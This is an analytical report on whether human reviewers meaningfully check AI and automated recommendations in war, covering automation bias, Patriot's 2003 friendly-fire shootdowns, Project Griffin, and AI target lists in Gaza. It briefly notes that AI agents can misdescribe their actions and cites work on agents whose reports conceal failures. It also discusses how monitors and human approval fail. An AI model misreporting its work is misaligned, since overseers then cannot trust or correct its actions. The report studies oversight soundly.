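# Human auditors under combat tempo: automation bias and the rubber-stamping of AI recommendations

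## What it means for a person to audit an AI's action

Armed forces are starting to use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. A common safeguard is to have a person check an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. This helps only if the person really checks, which is hard in war because people must decide quickly, they are tired, and the agent is usually right.

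In a hypothetical case, an AI agent defending an army's computer network proposes to cut off a supply depot because the depot's traffic resembles an intrusion. A separate monitoring program flags the proposal as suspicious because the depot handles ammunition orders. The duty officer sees the agent's summary and a confidence score, and has ninety seconds to approve or block the action. Blocking it lets the intruder move on to other machines if the intrusion is real, but approving it leaves a unit at the front waiting for shells if the depot was only running new software.

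The US Army is seeking agents that do this sort of work. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes Project Griffin, which would feed data from network sensors to agents that take defensive actions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Some agents already search the Pentagon's network every day. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, says that humans still answer for all the risk, but calls the balance a "delicate dance" because the agents move so much faster than people. The same command is also developing agents to attack and "neutralize" adversaries' systems, according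 to documents obtained by Biddle (2026) in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. US Cyber Command is testing different levels of human oversight and has ruled out fully autonomous deployment, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). A person therefore stays in the process for now, but that alone doesn't establish how much the person contributes.

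### The escalated audit

An escalated audit is a check in which an automated monitor passes an AI's suspicious action to a person, who approves or blocks it. This report calls that person the reviewer, whatever their military job title. An agent may take far more actions in a day than anyone could read, so the monitor sorts them and the reviewer sees only the ones that look worst.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies, advises that agents should by default stop and escalate to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain, and that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes an agent pausing before a consequential action and resuming only after an explicit, recorded human decision.

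A recorded decision proves that somebody pressed a button, but not that they checked the AI's recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the general point that having an overseer present does not make oversight reliable. It describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to them.

### Four conditions of a real audit

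An audit is real if the reviewer would probably have refused a bad proposal. Approval rates alone cannot show this. If 99 proposals in 100 are sound, careful and careless reviewers will both approve nearly everything and differ only on the unsound one. It is easier to check whether the reviewer could have refused for a good reason. To do so, the reviewer needs time, evidence that does not come from the machine, the competence to interpret that evidence, and the authority to refuse.

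An auditor with ninety seconds can read a summary but probably cannot ring the depot. Combat tempo, the rate at which an operation demands decisions, limits the time available for an audit, and AI tends to raise the tempo. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises commanders clearly presented options "within seconds" and says they remain in charge of every decision, but the department does not say how long a commander should spend on the options. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* cites claims that the US military struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds, but many staffs can work in parallel and prepare targets well in advance, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a single target. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting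 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing raised the same worry about tempo.

Having time to check helps little if the officer can only reread the agent's own account. Agents can misdescribe what they did, and Mitchell and colleagues cite work on agents whose reports conceal failures. They argue that a human in the loop helps only if that human "can independently see into the loop". In the depot case, the summary and the confidence score come from the same agent, so comparing them gives the officer no independent evidence. A call to the depot or a work order for the new software would provide some. The monitor's flag may be less independent, because although it comes from a different program, both programs may make the same mistake if they read the same sensors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends confirming the critical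 parts of an agent's output against multiple sources.

Competence is the condition that organisations most easily take for granted. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, point out that a human monitor must know how the system should behave, which requires a high level of expertise. They also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's concern that automated systems may still depend on the skills of people who once did the job by hand. Reviewers who have only watched the machine may never acquire those skills.

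Auditors need authority in practice as well as on paper. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the human's actions by default. If an officer must justify every refusal to a superior, but never an approval, the option to refuse is close to a pseudo-option.

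Sterz and colleagues list four requirements, which only partly match the four conditions above. Causal power, the ability to make a relevant change, corresponds to authority. Epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, covers both evidence and competence. Self-control includes being able to keep one's attention on the task, which depends partly on time and rest. The last requirement, fitting intentions, means that the overseer must actually want to reduce the risk, and it has no counterpart among the conditions above. It may matter more in an army than one would expect. Nobody on duty wants to leave a unit short of ammunition, but an officer under orders to keep the pace up may care more about clearing the queue than about making the right decisions.

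### Automation bias and its opposite

A reviewer can have time, evidence, competence and authority and still not examine the AI's action. The usual explanation is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two forms it most often takes. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the officer cuts off a healthy depot because the agent recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. Escalated audits are open to omission errors because a harmful action that the monitor fails to flag never reaches the reviewer.

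In *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both errors in an experiment for NASA. She had 80 students carry out a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported their position on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Those students knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the correct reading was on the screen.

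The students with the aid gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it, so the aid was a net benefit despite the errors it induced. They guessed that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still relied on it, which suggests that automation bias does not require a high opinion of the machine. It may be enough that following the prompt is less work than checking it.

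Students who miss a gauge in a joystick task are in a very different position from officers at war, whose mistakes can kill. But officers' expertise would not necessarily prevent similar errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This complacency affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not overcome it.

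People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than their own judgement. Sterz and colleagues note that people with too little trust in a system, or too much confidence in themselves, override accurate outputs. Kahn and colleagues discuss a military case of bias against automation. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although its AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a descending military one. The example is imperfect because the crew seems to have misread the system under extreme stress rather than considered its output and rejected it. In an escalated audit, an averse reviewer would block sound actions, and a reviewer who blocks everything may look strict but is not auditing either.

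Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation as a formality, without a check that could have led to refusal. The term describes the reviewer's behavior, which can result from automation bias or from other causes, such as an order to clear the queue by dawn.

### Authorising an action and halting a process

In the depot case, nothing happens until the officer approves. Many military systems instead act unless a person stops them. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the operator. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. An operator who does nothing therefore blocks the action at level five but allows it at level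 six.

The difference between authorising each action and only having a veto matters most when the reviewer cannot keep up. When each action needs authorisation, a queue builds up, and commanders notice it and may press for faster approvals. With only a veto, there is no queue to reveal the overload, because actions execute unless the reviewer stops them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed long before any specific failure.

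Supervisory control is further along the scale. The machine runs the process while a person watches and can intervene. Kahn and colleagues explain that the Army's Patriot air defence system and the Navy's AEGIS both have semi-automatic and automatic modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies threats and a person must decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets the set parameters, and a person can only halt it. Requiring a person to authorise each shot does not guarantee that they scrutinise it. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in practice fully automated.

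Hawley and colleagues cite studies in which even highly motivated operators struggled to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Designers sometimes respond by making operators keep a log, but operators can write entries without thinking about what the entries mean.

Project Griffin would mix these arrangements. Administrators would set "confidence thresholds" that determine how strongly the agents may respond. There would also be a master switch to stop pending actions and an "undo" function to reverse commands already given. Undo makes a bare veto easier to accept on a network than in air defence, because an operator can lift a firewall block but cannot recall a missile that has hit. Even so, if a block cuts off the depot for an hour, the damage may be done before anyone lifts it. An escalated audit also mixes arrangements, since the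 person authorises the flagged actions and at best supervises the rest.

### Three causes of an empty review

When a reviewer approves a proposal that should have been refused, the log entry looks much the same whatever the reason, with the proposal, a name, a time and an approval. The cause may be the reviewer's psychology, the organisation's orders and workload, or faulty information, and accounts of particular failures often don't distinguish between these.

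Some thought experiments help separate the possible causes of a failed audit. If a more alert officer with the same ninety seconds and the same sources would have caught the error, the cause was the reviewer's psychology. If giving the original officer an hour and the freedom to refuse would have changed the outcome, the cause was the organisation, which had left too little time or made it too hard to refuse. If the officer did check, but against an inventory that still listed the depot as closed, the cause was wrong information, and neither alertness nor an extra hour with the same inventory would have helped.

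In real cases, one cause feeds another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* traces automation bias, decision fatigue, disengagement and loss of skill to agents that work faster than people can review. On that account, a psychological failure can have an organisational origin. Kahn and colleagues likewise treat users, technical design and organisations as three sources of automation bias. That framework is sensible for prevention, but it makes the term so broad that nearly any bad approval can fall under it.

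Kahn and colleagues present the British Post Office case, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, for embezzlement, as a notable example of automation bias. But they also quote a researcher on the affair who blames a "gross failure of management". Automation bias, poor management and faulty accounts probably all contributed. Which cause is emphasized affects the choice of remedy, because inadequate training, incorrect data and too little time for review each need a different fix.

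Four views of human review in war differ largely in what they emphasize. One, based on the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which US missile crews hit friendly aircraft, is that people stop checking a machine they have come to trust. Critics of the AI-generated target lists in Gaza put more weight on volume and orders, which they argue would make the review meaningless no matter who did it. Those who start from the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, mainly blame data and software. The most hopeful view, based on laboratory research on trust, is that people with the right training review a machine's advice well.

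## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the view that crews stop checking a machine they trust

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Army then asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, how this had become possible. After more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems, he concluded in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Kahn and colleagues quote him on this point. Procedures give crew members a say, but if they don't know when the machine is likely to be wrong, they have no reason to question one recommendation rather than another, and the result is much the same as if the system had no crew.

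Much of the official record is still secret, but the published summaries and Hawley's writings are detailed enough to reconstruct both shootdowns. They support some parts of this view better than others.

### How Patriot fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. As MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains, computers use the altitude, speed and path of each object on the radar to sort friendly from hostile aircraft and to tell one type of missile from another. The crew sees the results as symbols on a screen. One officer identifies each object and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant fires. A tactical director runs a command centre at battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries.

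Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a person can influence an engagement once it has begun.

The engineers adapted automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley thought it was reasonable to let a computer run that battle. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where the computer is much more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

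The Gulf War of 1991 changed that. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was delighted with the results, and Hawley thinks this self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust. The success that gave the crews of 2003 their confidence was also much smaller than the Army believed. President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but according to MIT Technology Review, a congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that it had downed no more than four of 47.

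### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

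This account comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board traced almost everything that misled the Patriot crew to faults elsewhere. The symbol was wrong because the Army had programmed the computer with very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent fit those criteria. The aircraft did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

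The crew also could not easily ask anyone else, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew could have tried the radio relay, or perhaps called up the track's flight history. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, lists checking the history among the things a crew can do with an unknown track. They could also have waited, and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the computer was right and an anti-radiation missile was approaching, waiting could have killed them. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to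 react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, and much less on spotting false alarms.

It is not entirely clear how much of the decision was the crew's. Bertuccelli's slides describe both shootdowns as believed to have happened in automatic mode, while the Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew decided to engage and launched the missile. The Ministry's account is probably more reliable because it rests on a formal inquiry with access to American witnesses. If it is right, the Tornado shootdown is the closest of the Patriot incidents to an escalated audit that goes wrong. The machine presented a threat, and a person who had a minute to accept or reject it made a commission error by accepting it.

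US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command blamed the Tornado's faulty IFF equipment for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew. But the RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria and the routes that planners had given returning aircraft. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

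### The F-16

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery because he believed its radar had targeted his plane. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody. He was right about the radar. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that it had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile. The pilot had also mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one.

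This is the clearest example of a crewed system running as a fully automated one, since the crew had left. They had good reason to take cover, but that doesn't explain why they thought it acceptable to leave the system able to fire while nobody was watching it. Hawley's emphasis on trust seems right here.

### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the Tornado shootdown, Hawley says, commanders apparently wanted a person to take a "second look" at each target before Patriot fired. Units kept the system in automatic mode rather than switching every battery to semi-automatic, because ballistic missiles leave very little time, but they put their launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify targets, but no missile could launch until somebody brought a launcher back to ready.

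On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on Central Command's summary. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported it and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the missile was real.

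The tactical director then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so returning the launchers to ready allowed the system to fire at once, and it did. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he could see two missiles launching and tried to evade them. NBC News, citing his father's account of what Navy officials had said, reports that the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

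The failure of this added check is more instructive than the failure to check the Tornado, because commanders had introduced it to prevent another fratricide. In theory, the system now needed permission to fire, whereas before it would fire unless somebody objected. But the permission covered the launchers, not any particular target. Once the launchers were ready, the system would again fire automatically unless somebody stopped it. The director intended his order as preparation, but it had the effect of a command to shoot. He may have expected another check before firing, although his order had already given the only permission the system needed.

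Hawley says that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment. Either mistake was easy to make because the mode was set at the batteries, while the director gave the order from battalion headquarters. According to Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News, the way the battery reached launch status also violated "proper procedures", which the summary does not specify.

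A similar trap could exist in software. If the officer in the depot case has paused the AI agent and lifts the pause to see what it now proposes, that might also release every action in the queue. The officer would then have approved all of them without reading any. The master switch planned for Project Griffin would need to avoid this. The Army eventually replaced the standby arrangement with Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, operators must explicitly consent to engaging a track, so their approval at least applies to the track the system is about to shoot at.

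The agreement between the two batteries was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor record in the Gulf War, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's signals and generated false targets. If he was right, the same fault could have produced both reports, which the operators treated as separate evidence.

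Hawley and Central Command disagree about what was on the screen. Central Command said that the operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that the track was false and that the interceptors, which carry their own seekers, searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. A careful reviewer might have recognized a misclassified jet by sending an IFF query or checking a list of returning flights. But if the track was false, nothing would have answered the query, and the silence would have looked like further evidence of a hostile missile.

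### From design to trust

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were the fratricides, which killed three people. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users), Hawley (2007) calls this 18% fratricide rate unacceptable.

The same two errors are a tiny share of the friendly flights that Patriot could have hit. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the main campaign, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,000, but there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile, so even this low rate made nearly a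 fifth of its engagements fratricides. A crew would have had great difficulty learning this from experience, because most crews never saw a fatal error and the system had been right about nearly everything they did see.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team to find out what had led to the shootdowns. In an email, he described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley traced a chain of causes that began decades before the war.

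The chain of causes starts with what Hawley calls undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers automated functions without working out which tasks would be left for people, or whether people could do them. Operators were expected to handle whatever the system could not. Tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. The developers did not fully fix this, and information about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Meanwhile, Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged a culture of trusting the system without question.

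Training made matters worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" in place of judgement, and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Crews who had mastered the routines thought they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders, because the routines were what the Army tested. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley argues that by the time the war began, all this had made crews prone to automation bias.

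The Army's records from the time support parts of the chain. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper from its air defence school, noted that soldiers knew little about the data used to set up Patriot or how those data affected the air battle, and that Patriot sites across the region did not share information about the anomalies they experienced. The lessons-learned briefing described by Government Executive found that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft "atrophy".

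Hawley had also predicted the problem, which makes his explanation better than one produced entirely in hindsight. The 2005 report by Hawley and colleagues began as an unpublished paper he wrote in 1992, when he was trying to persuade the Army to be cautious with automatic mode. After the war, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Still, a warning that people will rely too much on automation is fairly general, and many different accidents would seem to confirm it.

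Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. When Vane asked for the work, he had already diagnosed a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation", and he did not want another dissection of the specific incidents. Hawley says openly that the causal chain explains events in a broad, conceptual way. The study gives a plausible history of how crews came to trust Patriot too much, but the team did not try to measure whether that trust, as opposed to a dead transponder or a missing radio, made the difference on either night.

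### The recommended reprimand

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, reasoning that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missiles but did not. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do and what their commanders had encouraged.

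The timing supports him. If White's father was right that the missiles took less than ten seconds, the director had less than ten seconds to realise that a launch he had not intended was under way, work out that the target was friendly, and get an abort order to the battery. Everything he had heard until then pointed to an incoming missile. The evidence for stopping may well have been on a screen somewhere, but that doesn't mean he could have used it in time. The better argument for holding him responsible is that a tactical director ought to know what the order "ready" does when a battery is in automatic mode. But it is reasonable to ask who should have taught him that, and why the Army relied on a safeguard that depended on his remembering it.

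The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over the system. This protects the reputation of the system and of those who built and bought it. The proposed reprimand fits her description closely, since it concentrated on the last few seconds of a failure that, by Hawley's account, had taken about 25 years to develop.

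However, the blame does not seem to have lasted. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that Central Command had decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, and nobody was disciplined over the Tornado either. White's father, an Air Force veteran who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. The Patriot cases therefore show that an institution can be tempted to blame the reviewer but can decide against it. The temptation may be greater with escalated audits, because they produce a log with one person's name beside each approval.

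### How much of this was bias

There are good reasons to doubt that trust alone explains the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board listed three shortfalls: first, the poor performance of the IFF system; second, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace; and third, Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training of crews to trust its software. It also warned that there was often too little data to pin down the exact causes. Other critics focused more on the technology. Postol suspected the interceptors' homing as well as the radar, and Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, blamed the software. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding likewise puts more weight on how the military acquired and developed the software.

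The information problem was clearest in the Tornado shootdown. The RAF board said that a working reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. It was more tentative about human judgement, saying that the system would "probably" have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing. A more alert crew with the same minute, screen and bad radio connection might well have fired too.

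The crews could have been more sceptical about the missing reply. The Defense Science Board said that the IFF system's poor performance was no surprise, because many training exercises had already shown it. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, silence is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Knowing this would have given a crew reason to hesitate, but a crew that trusted the equipment would have taken the silence as confirmation. The technical fault and the misplaced trust therefore made each other worse, so the blame can't be divided into a separate share for each.

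In a similar case at sea in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the ship's data link had been down for about three hours that evening. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation pointed to an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the IFF system were working properly. Better equipment would have helped, and so would the crew knowing that their equipment was not working.

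The stakes also give a crew reason to approve a doubtful recommendation, even if it isn't biased towards the machine. Bertuccelli notes that failing to stop a ballistic missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile kills 1,000 people and a mistaken shot kills ten, a crew trying to minimise expected deaths should fire whenever it thinks the chance of a real missile is above about 1%. These figures are rough, and they suit a missile aimed at a city better than one aimed at a radar. It would be fairer to criticise the crews, or the people who trained them, for neglecting quick checks. Coyle told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say in the decision to fire without adding much time to it.

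The F/A-18 shootdown does not fit well with the view that crews stop checking because they trust the machine. Trust may explain why the operators believed there was a missile, but it does not explain the launch, because the director had not yet decided to fire. His commanders had also stopped trusting automatic mode completely, which was why the launchers were on standby. The director misunderstood the equipment, and his harmless-sounding order caused it to launch. Hawley's point about training still holds, since a better-trained director would probably have avoided the mistake, but one who was only more suspicious of the computer could still have made it.

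The RAF board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained". They met the Army's standard, and the Army had taught them to trust the system. Their behaviour still counts as automation bias. But if soldiers trust a machine because their instructors told them to, the cause is at least as much organisational as psychological, and telling them to be more vigilant is unlikely to help much. Hawley largely agrees. In 2007 he warned against blaming the operators too much, and by 2017 he doubted whether any training was adequate for supervising such systems. He thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

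A strict check can stop a weapon from doing its job, as happened after Patriot shot down the F/A-18. The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its specific authorisation for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's judgement the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot launched nothing more during the main campaign and hit no more friendly aircraft. Luckily, as Hawley says, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at either.

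## AI target lists in Gaza and the view that volume and orders empty the review

Patriot crews engaged only 11 targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and spent most of the war waiting. Israeli intelligence staff in Gaza had far more to review. On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on southern Israel that killed nearly 1,200 people. In the first 35 days of the war that followed, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) attacked 15,000 targets. AI systems proposed many of them, and the IDF says a person had to approve the systems' proposals.

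Critics say that this approval was often a formality, and most of them blame the organisation rather than the reviewers' psychology. They argue that an alert and competent reviewer can still check nothing when the organisation has handed over more cases than anyone could examine, or has made it clear that a glance is enough.

Much of the evidence comes from Yuval Abraham and other journalists at +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet that works with the Hebrew site Local Call. Writing there, Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that a signature on each strike reveals very little when staff can approve targets in seconds. He retells a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000, and the chief of staff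 answered that the army lacked 5,000 approved targets. If the account is accurate, a shortage of vetted targets was limiting the bombing, and vetting was an obvious place to save time.

Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, who study the law of targeting, also warn in a 2025 paper that decision-support systems, which recommend targets but leave the decision to a person, can turn operators into passive recipients of machine output, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Over-reliance is normally the operator's own error, but *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the same paper for an exception when standing procedures require staff to carry out the machine's recommendations without thinking critically. Such a procedure would be a legal problem as well as a practical one, because the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is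 military.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, surveys 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm and concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Green thinks such a rule can be worse than no rule, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and lets the agency shift blame to whoever signs. He would make agencies produce evidence that the oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. He was writing about civilian government, but the same question of whether the oversight works arises when an army answers criticism by pointing to a human signature.

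### What Lavender and the Gospel did

The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that it was using the Gospel (Habsora) to produce targets quickly. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published later that month, drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said that the system recommended sites to bomb, including the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day. That is about 700 times the earlier rate, and no one claims that the number of analysts grew in proportion.

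Lavender ranked people by giving each a score from 1 to 100 (Fortune, 2024). *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) revealed the system's existence and reported that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation also published by the NZ Herald, gives the fullest account of how the scoring worked. A person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed their address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

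Each of these clues also fits many innocent people, and the war made at least one of them less useful. By late November 2023, 1.7 million of Gaza's residents had left their homes, according to UN figures that +972 cites. A recent change of address would then have been weak evidence against anyone, unless the army had adjusted the program. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

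A third program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted staff when a marked person entered the family home, so that the air force knew when to strike.

People were involved in this process at several points. An analyst decided whether to accept a name or building that the software proposed. A senior officer then added it to the target bank, the army's store of approved targets, and under the older procedure a military lawyer also had to validate it. Before a strike, staff estimated how many civilians it would kill, and a commander decided whether to go ahead.

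### One officer's 20 seconds

The best-known claim about the review comes from one of six Israeli intelligence officers whom Abraham interviewed, all of whom had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. He does not name them, and Dwoskin notes that describing Israeli military technology without permission is a crime. The officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was a man. Utrecht University quotes the officer as saying, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage."

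The 20-second claim began as one officer's description of a personal habit and grew as others repeated it. Later the same month, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers". By September, Sophia Goodfriend was writing in the London Review of Books that, according to whistleblowers, commanders had as little as 20 seconds to sign off a bombing, which turned the habit into a time limit.

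The officer reported doing dozens of these approvals a day. Even a hundred at 20 seconds each would take only about half an hour, so volume alone did not force that pace unless other duties filled the rest of the shift. Abraham's other findings suggest that orders were the reason. He reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and did not require them to check thoroughly why Lavender had selected someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

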